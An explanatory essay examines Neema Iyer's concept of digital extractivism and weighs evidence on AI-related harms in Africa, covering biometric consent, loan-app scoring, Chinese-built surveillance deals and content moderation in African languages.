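# Neema Iyer on AI systems built without African input and the harms they cause

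## Who Neema Iyer is and what she means by digital extractivism

Neema Iyer is an artist and technologist who founded Pollicy, a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. She criticises digital systems, including AI, that companies design elsewhere and use in Africa, or build from African data and labour. Most of her known statements on AI date from 2020 to 2023.

Iyer first meant to go into medicine but took a master's degree in public health instead, then joined a think tank, where she worked on mental health and technology. Her next employer made interactive voice response services, automated phone lines that play recorded speech and take the caller's answers. In Digital Earth's undated interview *Break the Digital Monoculture*, she explains that she had begun to doubt that text was a good way to reach people, and that voice left more room for local languages. She started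 Pollicy in 2017 to work with governments and civil society because she had seen a wide gap in data and digital literacy. A later interview, Stanford HAI's *Neema Iyer* (2022), introduces her as Pollicy's founder and director. Her biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* gives her title as founder and advisor, and lists a recent fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab and another in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation.

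The AI she mostly has in mind learns from examples. Before a program can recognise hate speech, people have to read many posts and tag each one as hateful or not, which is called data labelling. A program that has learned from those tags to sort new posts is called a classifier. Platforms such as Facebook use classifiers, alongside paid human reviewers, for content moderation, which means deciding whether to remove a post, limit it or leave it up. If nobody labels posts in a language, the platform has no data to train a classifier for it.

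### The concept and its nine forms

Iyer's central concept, digital extractivism, comes from *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, a report she wrote with Garnett Achieng, Favour Borokini and Uri Ludger, which Pollicy published in June 2021. They define it as exploitation that works through digitised goods and services and continues colonial habits of "value grabbing". The thing taken may be minerals, labour, data or even culture. A year later, Iyer described it to Stanford HAI as extraction "made possible by digitization and exacerbated through borderless capitalism". In other words, digital technology lets someone take data, labour, money or minerals from a place while most of the gain goes elsewhere.

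The four authors describe nine forms. They do not sort them by whether AI plays a part, but their descriptions allow a rough marking:

- Digital labour: companies hire where wages are lower or labour law is weaker, for data labelling and moderation among other work. AI directly.
- Illicit financial flows: companies shift profits so as to pay little tax. No AI.
- Data extraction: companies collect user data under weak privacy law and sell what they learn. AI in part, since it needs data.
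- Natural resource mining: the standard case is coltan, an ore used in electronics. No AI.
- Infrastructure monopolies: foreign firms build and control the networks. AI in part, through facial recognition deals.
- Digital lending: apps judge borrowers from the contents of their phones and charge high interest. AI directly.
- Funding structures: investors favour foreign founders. No AI.
- Beta testing: companies and aid agencies try out systems on people with little power to refuse. AI directly.
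- Platform governance: foreign platforms write the rules on speech and automate them. AI directly.

AI is central to four of the nine, and a reader can learn little about AI from a figure on tax avoidance, for example, even when it appears in the same argument.

The evidence under these headings is uneven. Iyer and her colleagues describe their method in one sentence, as a desk review of academic literature, opinion pieces and blog posts, plus in-depth interviews with an unstated number of experts. They then pick a case or two for each form. These cases can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or whether the same companies behave better on other continents. Iyer told Digital Earth that sources were hard to find and that some came from "questionable companies", which are far better funded than universities. The loan-app interest rates of 365 to 876 percent that she repeated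 in 2022, for example, come from Hindenburg Research, a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls.

Digital extractivism overlaps with data colonialism, which the 2021 report's glossary defines as the extraction, control and commercial use of citizens' data, with or without their explicit consent, over networks that mostly Western companies developed and own. Digital extractivism is broader because it also covers coltan, call-centre wages and unpaid tax. The report applies the term to Chinese companies as well, and to African companies that adopt the same practices.

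The other term belongs to Abeba Birhane, who was a doctoral researcher in Dublin when she published it. Unlike Iyer, she is concerned with who gets to define the problem. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, takes the example of Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population density of most of the continent. In her account, the company made itself the authority on what counts as knowledge about where Africans live. When profit-seeking firms export software, they also export their own idea of what needs fixing. A technology company could meet much of Iyer's complaint by paying full taxes and fair wages, but this would address little of Birhane's. Birhane criticizes the business model of the largest companies and says she does not reject AI in general, or even AI that originated in the West. She cites with approval a machine-learning model from a Kenyan-led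 team that spots early disease in cassava plants.

### The colonial analogy, premise by premise

Both writers compare technology companies with colonial powers. Birhane notes an important difference herself: colonial rule came mainly from governments and rested on brute force, whereas the companies work through software and infrastructure. If the analogy holds, then, it holds for the pattern of who gains and who decides. Iyer does not number her premises, but there seem to be four:

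1. Value produced in Africa leaves it.
2. Outsiders set the terms on which it leaves.
3. The people concerned have not consented, or could not refuse.
4. The arrangement holds back local industry.

Iyer compares data with South African diamonds in the 1860s and with the cash crops of West and Central Africa, which communities produced for distant European markets while their own markets stayed underdeveloped. The problem with the comparison is that a diamond can be in only one place, while data can be exported without being used up. A company could keep a record of what someone in Kampala searched for on a server in California and send a copy back to Kampala for next to nothing.

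Iyer and colleagues offer a decent reply near the end of the 2021 report. They point out that companies can treat user data as a trade secret, which keeps search records or high-resolution satellite images of African villages from the African governments and firms that might use them. The data would be easy to copy, but the owner does not allow it. This saves the premise, but the wrong becomes withholding data rather than taking it, which would point to a duty to share data more than to a ban on exporting it. A start-up in Portugal cannot get Google's search records either, so the reply supports a complaint about concentrated corporate power more readily than one about colonialism.

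Money does leave Africa, though the sums are vague. Iyer cites an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that Africa loses $50 billion to $80 billion a year to tax avoidance. She also cites a United Nations commission's estimate of about $89 billion a year, which the 2021 report describes as capital flight. Neither figure isolates technology companies. The report's figure for Uber, about $2.1 billion of 2019 revenue, covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. Birhane gives more exact figures for Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company. Vodafone held 40 percent of the shares and mainly wealthy foreign investors another 25 percent, but the Kenyan government held 35 percent, so a good part of the profit stayed in Kenya.

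Users also get something in return. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, defends the colonial comparison but still credits the large companies with improving internet access in underserved areas. Iyer would probably agree, since she has praised remote work and what social media did for feminist organising. Her best answer is that a bargain can benefit both sides and still be a bad one for the weaker side. The report's comparison with colonial railways, which were laid to carry raw materials to port, fits that answer. But this makes the claim one about how the gains are shared, and testing it would require comparing what users receive with what companies earn in each country. The 2021 report contains no such estimate.

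The second premise was stronger in 2021 than it is now. That year WhatsApp told users that it would share some of their data with Facebook. By the account of Iyer and her co-authors, people in the European Union could opt out, while people in India and Africa had to accept or leave, until WhatsApp backed down. The same company was offering different terms in different places, apparently according to the strength of local law. African law has since filled in, at least on paper. The 2021 report has 17 African countries with comprehensive data protection laws in 2020; Salami cites a 2023 count of 36, of which 26 had a data protection authority. (The two counts may not use the same test.)

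Uganda went further in July 2025, when its Personal Data Protection Office ruled against Google on a complaint from four citizens. Google had argued that the rules on sending data abroad applied only to companies established or resident in Uganda. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Uganda data protection regulator clarifies compliance requirements for offshore entities* (2025), the office held that the law covers anyone, anywhere, who handles Ugandan citizens' personal data. It gave Google 30 days to register, supply contact details for a data protection officer and document the legal basis for its transfers. The sanctions are mild. Registration costs about $30, and the office can impose fines but cannot award compensation. Still, an African regulator set terms for an American company, which counts against the premise that outsiders set them.

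### SafeBoda and the question of consent

Consent can fail because people cannot realistically refuse, as with refugees who must give biometric data to receive aid. It can also fail because people do not know what they are agreeing to, as with users of SafeBoda, a Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app. SafeBoda is a hard case for the extractivism analogy because the company at fault was local.

Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan civil society group, reported in July 2020 that SafeBoda was passing users' personal data to third parties without their knowledge. Parliament's Speaker then had the National Information Technology Authority, the data regulator at the time, investigate. The 2021 report wrongly states that SafeBoda was "cleared of any wrongdoing". The regulator found no evidence that SafeBoda sold data, and Nile Post's *NITA report clears SafeBoda on customer data selling claims* (2021) put this finding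 in its headline, which may explain the mistake. But the same article reports that the regulator also found SafeBoda had broken the Data Protection and Privacy Act by disclosing user data to CleverTap, a US analytics company, relying on consent that was neither specific nor informed. Privacy International's *A win for Unwanted Witness* quotes the regulator's report to the same effect and adds that SafeBoda had until the end of May 2021 to amend its privacy notices. SafeBoda responded in Daily Monitor's *We are improving our privacy rules* that the disagreement was largely about what counts as consent, a point still under debate, and that it had since made its policies more explicit.

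The error weakens the paper's own case, because the corrected finding makes SafeBoda good evidence for the third premise. It is much weaker evidence for the others, since a Ugandan company chose the American service for its own marketing and a Ugandan authority applied Ugandan law to the result. Iyer and her co-authors argue that local offenders copy extractive practices because they are unaware of the harm or need to stay competitive. They may well be right, but that makes the practice extractive without making it especially colonial, and a rule aimed only at foreign companies would not have covered it.

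### Who gets funded, and the 47,000 percent

For the fourth premise, Iyer told Stanford HAI that foreign technology companies prevent local technology sectors from developing. She also said that a white founder is 47,000 percent more likely to get funding in Kenya than in the United States. The 2021 report includes the same claim, which it takes from a July 2020 newspaper article.

The number is older than that. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Do You Know the Money Belongs to the Company?’* attributes a figure of "nearly 50,000 percent" to a Medium post from that February, and TechCabal's *Nudges and shoves* names the entrepreneur Roble Musse as the writer of a much-cited February blog post on the subject. Quartz's *White privilege is hurting black founders in African startups* gives the figures Musse used. White founders led 70 percent of the Kenyan start-ups that raised at least $1 million in 2018,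 while expatriates made up 0.15 percent of Kenya's population. Seventy divided by 0.15 is about 467, or 46,700 percent, which is very probably where the 47,000 comes from.

If so, the United States isn't part of the calculation. The figure compares white founders' share of funded companies with a share of the Kenyan population. It is unclear whose share that is, because TP Insights' *Silicon Valley VCs are chasing Africas startups* gives the 0.15 percent as white people, while Quartz gives it as expatriates. The figure also doesn't measure anyone's chance of success, because most Kenyans never pitch to a venture capitalist. No source in this chain of citations reports how many people applied, but if expatriates made up half of the applicants, a 70 percent share of the winners would make them a little over twice as likely as other applicants to get the money.

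The figure can support the claim that white founders were heavily over-represented among a small number of well-funded Kenyan companies. Other counts are consistent with this. Of the 17 Kenyan companies that raised $1 million or more in 2019, TechCabal lists 11 with only expatriate founders and one with only local founders. But Kenya looks like an extreme case. Among 31 such companies elsewhere in Africa, excluding Nigeria and South Africa, 14 had only expatriate founders, 10 had only local founders and 7 had both.

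Colonnelli, Cruz and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Startups in Africa*. They matched venture capital deals from 2010 to 2024 with founders' education and work histories, and surveyed 4,444 founders in 51 countries. About 80 percent of the deals involved a foreign investor, and more than 60 percent of funded founders had studied or worked outside Africa. Once funded, foreign and foreign-connected founders did not systematically do better than the rest, so higher returns are unlikely to be the main reason investors pick them. Founders tended to raise money from countries where they had studied or worked, which fits Iyer's complaint that funding depends on familiarity.

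It fits the fourth premise less well. In the economists' model, local founders lose out because local capital is scarce, few of them get as far as seeking investment, and they lack connections to investors abroad. Lowering the barriers to local capital to a European benchmark raises start-up activity in the model by 13 percent. Giving local founders equal access to foreign investors raises it by 10.9 percent but makes the sector more dependent on foreign money. These results cover start-ups of every kind, not AI companies in particular, but they suggest that foreign capital increases the number of African start-ups even though many African founders don't receive it.

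## Unrepresentative data, tests without consent and imported surveillance

In Mackereth's *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*, an undated interview for the podcast The Good Robot, Iyer said that most people who build digital technology mean well but have blind spots that can lead to harm. A Silicon Valley developer who has never been to Africa, for example, assumes that internet speeds there are the same as at home. The program then uses a lot of data, which is expensive in Kampala, and loads badly on an old phone. Its text is in English or another colonial language. The people who test it before release can already use it, so nobody notices these problems. Iyer made an exception for tools whose makers can foresee the harm, such as software for surveillance or for cutting off people's benefits.

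Her point about cost is well supported. Msonza (2025) reports in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* that a gigabyte of mobile data in Zimbabwe cost $43.75 in 2023 and $3 or $4 in 2024. A good entry-level smartphone there still costs about $69.

But the term "blind spot" may be misleading, because it suggests that the company would fix the problem once somebody pointed it out. Iyer herself said that outsiders overlook Africa because its markets are small and its people have little to spend. A company could know about slow connections and decide that supporting them isn't worth the engineering time.

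Facebook addressed the cost of data with Free Basics, an app for visiting a limited set of websites without data charges, which was live in 28 African countries by July 2019. Iyer and colleagues still object to it because Facebook chooses the sites and keeps the data on its own servers. This makes the app extractive in their sense, even though it removes the charges.

### Data that are biased, missing or out of reach

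In *What does the future of feminist AI look like?*, an essay for Germany's cultural institute, the Goethe-Institut, Iyer takes an example from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*. Software judged the beauty contest Beauty AI, and almost all of the 44 winners were white. Iyer calls the example trivial but notes that Benjamin goes on to discuss similar software in policing, prisons and welfare.

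Iyer doesn't say whether Beauty AI chose its winners because it learned from ratings that favoured white faces or because its training photographs included very few dark-skinned faces. More photographs of dark-skinned people would help with the second problem. If the ratings were biased, however, adding African faces with the same low ratings would reinforce the preference. The ratings would have to change, or people would have to decide that software shouldn't score beauty at all.

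Many of the people she worries about aren't in the data at all. She put internet access in Uganda at 30 to 50 percent of the population, and the gap between men and women in sub-Saharan Africa at 30 to 40 percent, citing GSMA, the mobile industry's association. If 30 percent of Ugandans are online, and women are 30 percent less likely to be online than men, then about 35 percent of men and 25 percent of women are online, assuming equal numbers of each. Software trained on online behaviour would then have no data from about three in four Ugandan women. Access has probably risen since she spoke, but Msonza gives a figure of only 38.4 percent for Zimbabwe in January 2025.

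To include these women in the data, someone has to make internet access affordable for them or interview them in person, and either would also make them easier to track. Relabelling the existing data would not help them.

Iyer's third worry is about phone companies. She told Mackereth that they hold the largest African datasets and that most of the companies belong to foreign firms, from India or France for example. These records exist, but researchers lack permission to use them. Someone studying how people move between Ugandan districts during an epidemic needs a law or a contract that gives them access to the phone company's records, with names removed.

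Foreign ownership seems to be the smaller part of this problem. A locally owned company could just as easily refuse to share phone records, and a government with the power to demand them could use them to track its opponents as well as the spread of disease. The records also leave out people without phones, so sharing them would not make up for the women missing from the data.

### Tests on people who cannot refuse

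Iyer criticizes companies for not testing their products on Africans, and also for testing them on Africans who have no real power to refuse, often for someone else's benefit. The two criticisms are consistent, since a developer who tries out an early version with volunteers in Kampala and then fixes it for users there would satisfy both.

Her main example is the biometric registration of refugees in Ethiopia, which includes iris scans. She and her co-authors rely on research by The Engine Room, a non-profit that studies how civil society uses technology and data. Its researchers found in 2019 that refugees who wanted help appeared to have no choice but to give their biometric data to UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, and to the host government. Some thought the iris scan was a check for disease. Refugees have also said they fear their data will reach the governments they fled, although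 Ethiopian law forbids sharing it with outsiders.

Iyer and colleagues write that UNHCR denies aid to people who refuse to register. They don't include a reply from the agency, though they do say that UNHCR and the World Food Programme have promoted biometrics to partner organisations as a way to show that their aid works.

This is good evidence that consent was missing but weaker evidence of an experiment. Iyer told Digital Earth that "tech for good" projects often start in Africa without having been tried anywhere else, and that 95 percent of them fail, but she gave no source for the number. The 2021 report gives no error rate for the Ethiopian scans. Errors would matter a great deal because a refugee whom the system fails to recognise could lose access to food, though even a perfect scanner would not solve the problem of consent.

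Baker, in *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, reports something similar from another of The Engine Room's studies. Farmworkers in a focus group said they didn't trust the government with their data but handed it over because they were hungry. Baker concludes that nobody can give meaningful consent when the alternative is starvation. The study consisted of seven interviews and six focus groups, and Baker warns against generalising from it.

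Baker also mentions a cash transfer pilot in Zimbabwe's Rushinga District, which the ministry of labour ran with the World Food Programme and the UN children's fund. The pilot used digital identities but left out biometrics because the government had not approved their collection. So an agency can at least sometimes run a digital system without scanning anyone. Offering refugees in Ethiopia a system like this as an alternative would give them a real choice, though it might lead to more duplicate claims.

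Kenyan borrowers were freer to refuse, but they probably didn't know what they were taking part in. Iyer and colleagues, citing a 2020 article from the Center for Financial Inclusion, say that loan apps trained their scoring software by lending to people without checking whether they could repay. The software needs examples of both good and bad borrowers to tell them apart, so defaults are as useful for training as repayments. A new lender has no examples, so it gives small loans to almost anyone, collects call logs, contacts, locations and text messages from their phones, and waits to see who repays.

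The lender also pays something for its data, because it loses money on each default, and any lender to people without bank records has to learn somehow who will repay. But the borrower who defaults is left with a debt, and some lenders contact a debtor's friends and family to shame the debtor into paying.

Hindenburg Research, a short seller, reported interest rates of 365 to 876 percent a year for the loan apps of Opera, a Norwegian company. At those rates, simple interest on $10 for 30 days is $3 to $7.20. An annual rate exaggerates the cost for someone who borrows once and repays on time, but not for someone who takes out one loan to pay off another, which Iyer and colleagues describe as a common trap. They don't connect Opera in particular with lending to train software, which is a separate allegation.

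Their clearest example of testing in Africa for use elsewhere is Cambridge Analytica. They say the political consultancy tried out its targeting on Kenyan and Nigerian voters, exploiting ethnic and religious fears, before it worked on elections in the United States and Britain.

### The CloudWalk deal in Zimbabwe

In a short, undated questionnaire for the Goethe-Institut, Iyer wrote that her "worst AI nightmare" is facial recognition in government surveillance. Zimbabwe's 2018 agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, is relevant to both this fear and her argument about extraction. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, CloudWalk was to provide facial recognition for financial services and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and to help set up a national database of faces.

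According to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020), CloudWalk would get Zimbabwean faces to train its facial recognition software. Such software turns a photograph into measurements and compares them with those of known faces. It tends to do badly on kinds of faces that were rare in its training data. A company that solved this problem early would have an advantage over American and European rivals.

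It is much less clear that CloudWalk ever got the faces. In May 2018, Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported that the company was training on data it had collected itself while it waited for Zimbabwe's database. Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, a 2024 study that draws on interviews and surveys of Zimbabwean experts, says the government did hand over huge amounts of biometric data. But Travers bases this partly on an interview that Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk research director, gave to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Biometric Update seems to have relied on the same interview to report that the database had not yet arrived.

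Travers also cites researchers who think the deal stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount. In June 2022 Biometric Update ran the headline *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, but according to the article, CloudWalk was only "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters.

Zimbabwe appears to have received some cameras. Travers cites confirmation from a former presidential adviser, and a journalist's reports that the government was collecting data with facial recognition cameras at airports and border points. An agreement was probably signed and some equipment delivered, while a transfer of facial data is plausible but poorly documented. Msonza reports that by 2025, facial recognition cameras in Harare came under a partnership with a different company, Vitronic Machine Vision Middle East of the United Arab Emirates.

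Zimbabwe's government was an active party, which counts against any picture of African governments as passive recipients. Yao told the Global Times that the government had come to Guangzhou for a whole package of infrastructure and technology. Baker reports that it later realised what its citizens' data was worth to China and demanded a better deal, which led another Chinese company, Hikvision, to make an offer. "We were just giving away our data", said a consultant in the negotiations. But a better price would have gone to the government and done little for the people whose faces were on offer. Travers notes that both deals went ahead without public consultation or parliamentary approval.

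### Huawei in Uganda and the spread of cameras

*Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, a 2019 Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, covers the dispute over the system. Police said it would cut violent crime. Opposition leaders said the police were too corrupt and overburdened to identify criminals from the footage, and might use it against demonstrators before the 2021 election.

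Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*, written by the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness, describes 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators in greater Kampala alone. Police planned to connect the cameras with tax, identity and immigration records. The police confirmed that they buy equipment from Huawei, but the contract is secret, so Ugandans can't check how much of the data the company keeps.

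The gravest allegation, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2019, is that Huawei technicians secretly helped Ugandan security officers spy on political opponents. Huawei rejected this account. The law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) describes the help as intercepting the opposition's communications. If true, the allegation is a reason to distrust both Huawei and the police with cameras, but it isn't about the cameras and so isn't evidence of how the police used them.

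There is now much more evidence from other countries. CMS summarises a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. The researchers found that 11 African governments had spent over $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology, much of it with soft loans from Chinese banks that tied the money to Chinese equipment. Nigeria spent $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 a head, against about $2 in Nigeria. (An earlier estimate from the same institute, in *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*, seems to cover more kinds of surveillance, so the two figures can't be used to work out a trend.)

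The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and few prosecutions that relied on the footage. The cameras may still have some effect, but after spending this much, governments could be expected to have evidence of it. The finding is the best answer so far to what the Ugandan police said in 2019. In Kenya, the authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests, and several of those activists were later abducted, though this sequence alone doesn't establish that the cameras led anyone to them. None of the 11 governments had assessed the risks to human rights beforehand.

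The surveillance equipment is imported, but African leaders also have their own reasons for buying it. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, as the South China Morning Post reports, and firms from South Korea, Israel, France and the United States, among others, compete for contracts. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) finds that African leaders buy Chinese systems because they are available and affordable, and because they hope to fill gaps in infrastructure and deal with threats to public security. Its researchers also warn against romanticising African choice while ignoring what limits it.

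In September 2026 Malawi's own telecoms regulator recommended AI cameras across the city of Blantyre (Whitehead, 2026, *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*). A rule against foreign vendors would not stop a government from wanting such cameras. Iyer allows for local motives, telling Mackereth that there is a lot of money to be made in procurement and criticising governments in the Goethe-Institut essay for "murky" contracts.

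### Better accuracy and worse surveillance

In the same questionnaire where she named her nightmare, Iyer wrote that the future of AI needs "intentional inclusivity". The two answers are hard to reconcile if inclusivity means more African faces in the training data. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, points to two harms from poor accuracy on dark-skinned faces. The software can match an innocent person to somebody else, or fail to recognise someone entitled to a service. Better data would reduce both harms, which would plainly be good for a refugee trying to collect food.

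Whether more accurate street cameras help people depends on whom the police are looking for. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, including all 200 government critics on a police list. A poor system finds 120 of the critics and wrongly flags 1,000 other people. After training on more African faces, it finds 190 critics and wrongly flags 100 other people. The improvement spares 900 bystanders a false accusation, but it also helps the police find 70 more critics, who have the most to fear from the government.

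A limit on who can go on the list, and a court that can enforce it, would protect the critics. Bystanders also need somewhere to complain. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports the institute's finding that none of the 11 countries gives people adequate redress when smart surveillance makes errors. The US military has its own reasons to publicise Chinese surveillance, but the finding is the institute's. So inclusivity would have to mean giving people a say in whether the cameras go up at all. This fits what Iyer says elsewhere about Africans deciding which technologies they want, though she doesn't apply it to the accuracy problem.

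### "Not yet" in Africa

Iyer told Mackereth that the global North had already seen AI discriminate against black and brown people and enable surveillance, but that "we're not yet, not yet seeing this in the African context". This is hard to reconcile with her Goethe-Institut essay, which lists facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda and predatory lending in Kenya, all examples she takes from Birhane, and with the 2021 report, which goes into more detail.

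The dates don't explain it, because she had probably already published the African cases when she made the remark in the interview. The essay is probably from 2020 or soon after, since she describes Mozilla's 2020 awards as recent, and the report came out in June 2021. The interview is probably from July 2021, because she mentions an incident "two days ago" that set off racism on social media, which would fit the abuse of Black England footballers after the European Championship final on 11 July.

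Iyer was more careful in an interview with Digital Earth after the June 2021 report, where she said that automated decisions about social services and visas were "not as much happening" in Africa. That claim is about how common one kind of AI was, and it is compatible with loan apps in Kenya and cameras in Kampala. She probably meant something similar on the podcast, where her larger point was that Africans still had time to choose what they wanted from AI. But on the podcast she also mentioned surveillance, and that part of her remark was wrong when she made it.

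The more careful version has held up fairly well. Msonza still described AI in Zimbabwe as "nascent" in September 2025, in the same study that covers Harare's facial recognition cameras. But the 11 countries that have already bought street cameras have mostly lost the chance to decide about them beforehand.

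## Content moderation in African languages and the workers behind it

Platforms were already using AI to moderate Africans' posts when Iyer said on the podcast that the harms of AI had yet to reach the continent. The 2021 report discusses content moderation under two headings because moderation serves African users badly and companies hire low-paid Africans to do it.

### How a platform moderates a post

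A platform starts with written rules about what people may post. Software checks new posts, usually with a classifier that estimates how likely each one is to break a rule. If the score is very high, the platform may remove the post at once or show it to fewer people. A post may go to a human reviewer if its score is less clear or if a user reports it. The reviewer decides whether the post breaks the rules, and the person who wrote it can usually appeal.

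All of this works worse in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech for training software. Swahili is one, even though more than 100 million people speak it. If a platform hasn't translated its rules, users can't tell what they may post or what they should report.

The software then has to identify each post's language. AI specialists interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) said that language detection does badly on posts that mix languages, as many East Africans do online. One company tried to send posts to reviewers who knew the language, but often failed for this reason.

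Next, the software breaks words into fragments that are frequent in its training text. This suits English better than Swahili, which can express a whole sentence in one word. *Tupatane*, "let's meet each other", consists of *tu* (we), *pat* (meet) and *ane* (each other). If the software cuts the word in the wrong places, it will have difficulty learning what it means.

The words used in hate speech also change. A researcher in Tanzania told Shahid and colleagues that people used *madoadoa*, "spots", to stir up hatred around Kenya's 2007 election. In 2022 they used *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. A classifier trained only on the older posts would miss the new slogan and might remove a harmless post about a spotted dress.

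User reports could make up for a weak classifier, but only if someone acts on them. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, surveyed social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. Of the 107 who had reported a post, about 46 percent said the platform took action, though some of the other reports may not have warranted any. One Tanzanian repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated a relative, but it was still there a month later. After she emailed someone she knew at Meta, Facebook's owner, the account was gone in under two hours.

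The human reviewer may not understand the post either. In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, many of them in languages he didn't know, such as Luo and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had reported it. This practice lets a group silence someone by reporting them together, and it leaves a call to violence up if only sympathisers see it.

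More language data wouldn't prevent every mistake, because avoiding some takes knowledge of a country's politics. Iyer and colleagues describe how platforms flagged posts with the hashtag #EndSars as false news because they confused Nigeria's Special Anti-Robbery Squad with the disease SARS.

### The violence after Hachalu Hundessa's death

The report's main case is Ethiopia. Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer and activist, was assassinated in Addis Ababa on 29 June 2020. Hate speech and calls for violence spread on social media, 166 people died in the unrest by the report's count, and the government shut down the internet.

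According to Iyer and colleagues, Facebook had not published its rules in any widely spoken Ethiopian language at the time and had no full-time staff in the country. Nobody outside the company knew how many reviewers could read Amharic or Tigrinya. In 2019 Facebook had promised to hire 100 moderators through a contractor, Samasource, to cover all of Africa, an average of fewer than two per country.

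Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents after the report came out. Stanford HAI summarises them in the introduction to its 2022 interview with Iyer. Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages when Hundessa died. Employees also warned managers about the potential for violence there, writing that "current mitigation strategies are not enough". This looks more like neglect than like one of the innocent blind spots Iyer described to Mackereth, but the introduction doesn't date the warnings, so they may have come after the killing.

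The report's account of the killing is doubtful. It says that the assassination followed "a politically-motivated disinformation campaign on Facebook", but cites no source and identifies no posts. Stanford HAI's introduction blames a nationalist group with a history of violent attacks, also without a source, and mentions hate speech on Facebook only in the hours after the killing. Both accounts could be true, but only the report suggests, without proof, that Facebook played a part in the murder.

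The evidence that hate speech spread on Facebook after the murder, and that the company was badly prepared for it, is much stronger than the evidence that the posts raised the death toll. Stanford HAI attributes the allegation about the death toll to activists and human rights groups. It is plausible, but neither account traces an attack to a post. By the report's figures, 21 million of Ethiopia's 112 million people, just under a fifth, used the internet. They could have passed on what they read, but the shutdown would have cut most of them off.

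The sequence of events is clearer in a later Ethiopian case. In an opinion piece, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) describes the murder of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. A viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was then at war with the government. Some commenters urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first such post, a group of men followed him home and shot him.

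His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The other plaintiffs were the Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser whom posts had falsely called a rebel agent. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts. To show that this caused the murder, they would still need evidence that the killers acted on posts they saw.

Meta replied that it isn't registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts. The High Court refused to throw out the case, because workers at a centre in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook's posts when the petition was filed. By that reasoning, a company that hires reviewers in an African country may also expose itself to that country's courts. Meta was due back in court on 12 November 2026 to oppose new evidence.

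### Language coverage in 2025 and 2026

Chamisa cites a 2025 study that found meaningful coverage of only 42 African languages in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That is about 2 percent of the continent's 2,000 or more languages. The four languages the models handled consistently were Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy, which leaves out Hundessa's language, Oromo.

These figures describe language models in general, and a platform's moderation software may do better or worse. TikTok said it combines technology with human moderators across many languages and is expanding its coverage, but declined to say which African languages its software covers. Iyer and colleagues complained about the same secrecy in 2021. Chamisa has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that makes moderation tools for African-language videos.

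TikTok removed more than 450,000 Kenyan videos in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second. These totals don't show whether moderation got better or worse, because they don't include how many of the removed videos broke the rules.

Elswah's study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, examines content moderation in Swahili, one of the few African languages that human moderators cover. It combines a survey of 143 frequent social media users, 23 interviews and a roundtable with ten language researchers. The survey is too small to represent two countries. The interviews are more valuable because 14 of them were with current or former moderators, whose employers generally forbid them to discuss the work.

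Elswah found that Meta applied the same rules everywhere and had its Kenyan moderators judge English posts from as far away as Norway. TikTok gave its moderators only East African posts and adapted some rules. For example, moderators had to tag videos of khat, a leaf people chew as a stimulant, if the videos came from Tanzania, but not if they came from Kenya, where khat is a cash crop.

Both companies relied on contractors in Nairobi that hired Kenyans almost exclusively, although Tanzania has more Swahili speakers. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. One former moderator said the analyst who checked the work was Kenyan too. When a Tanzanian post was unclear, the analyst would say to make a decision and discuss it later in training, but a wrong decision still lowered the moderator's score. Another moderator had a target of 1,000 posts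 a day, or about 25 seconds each over seven working hours.

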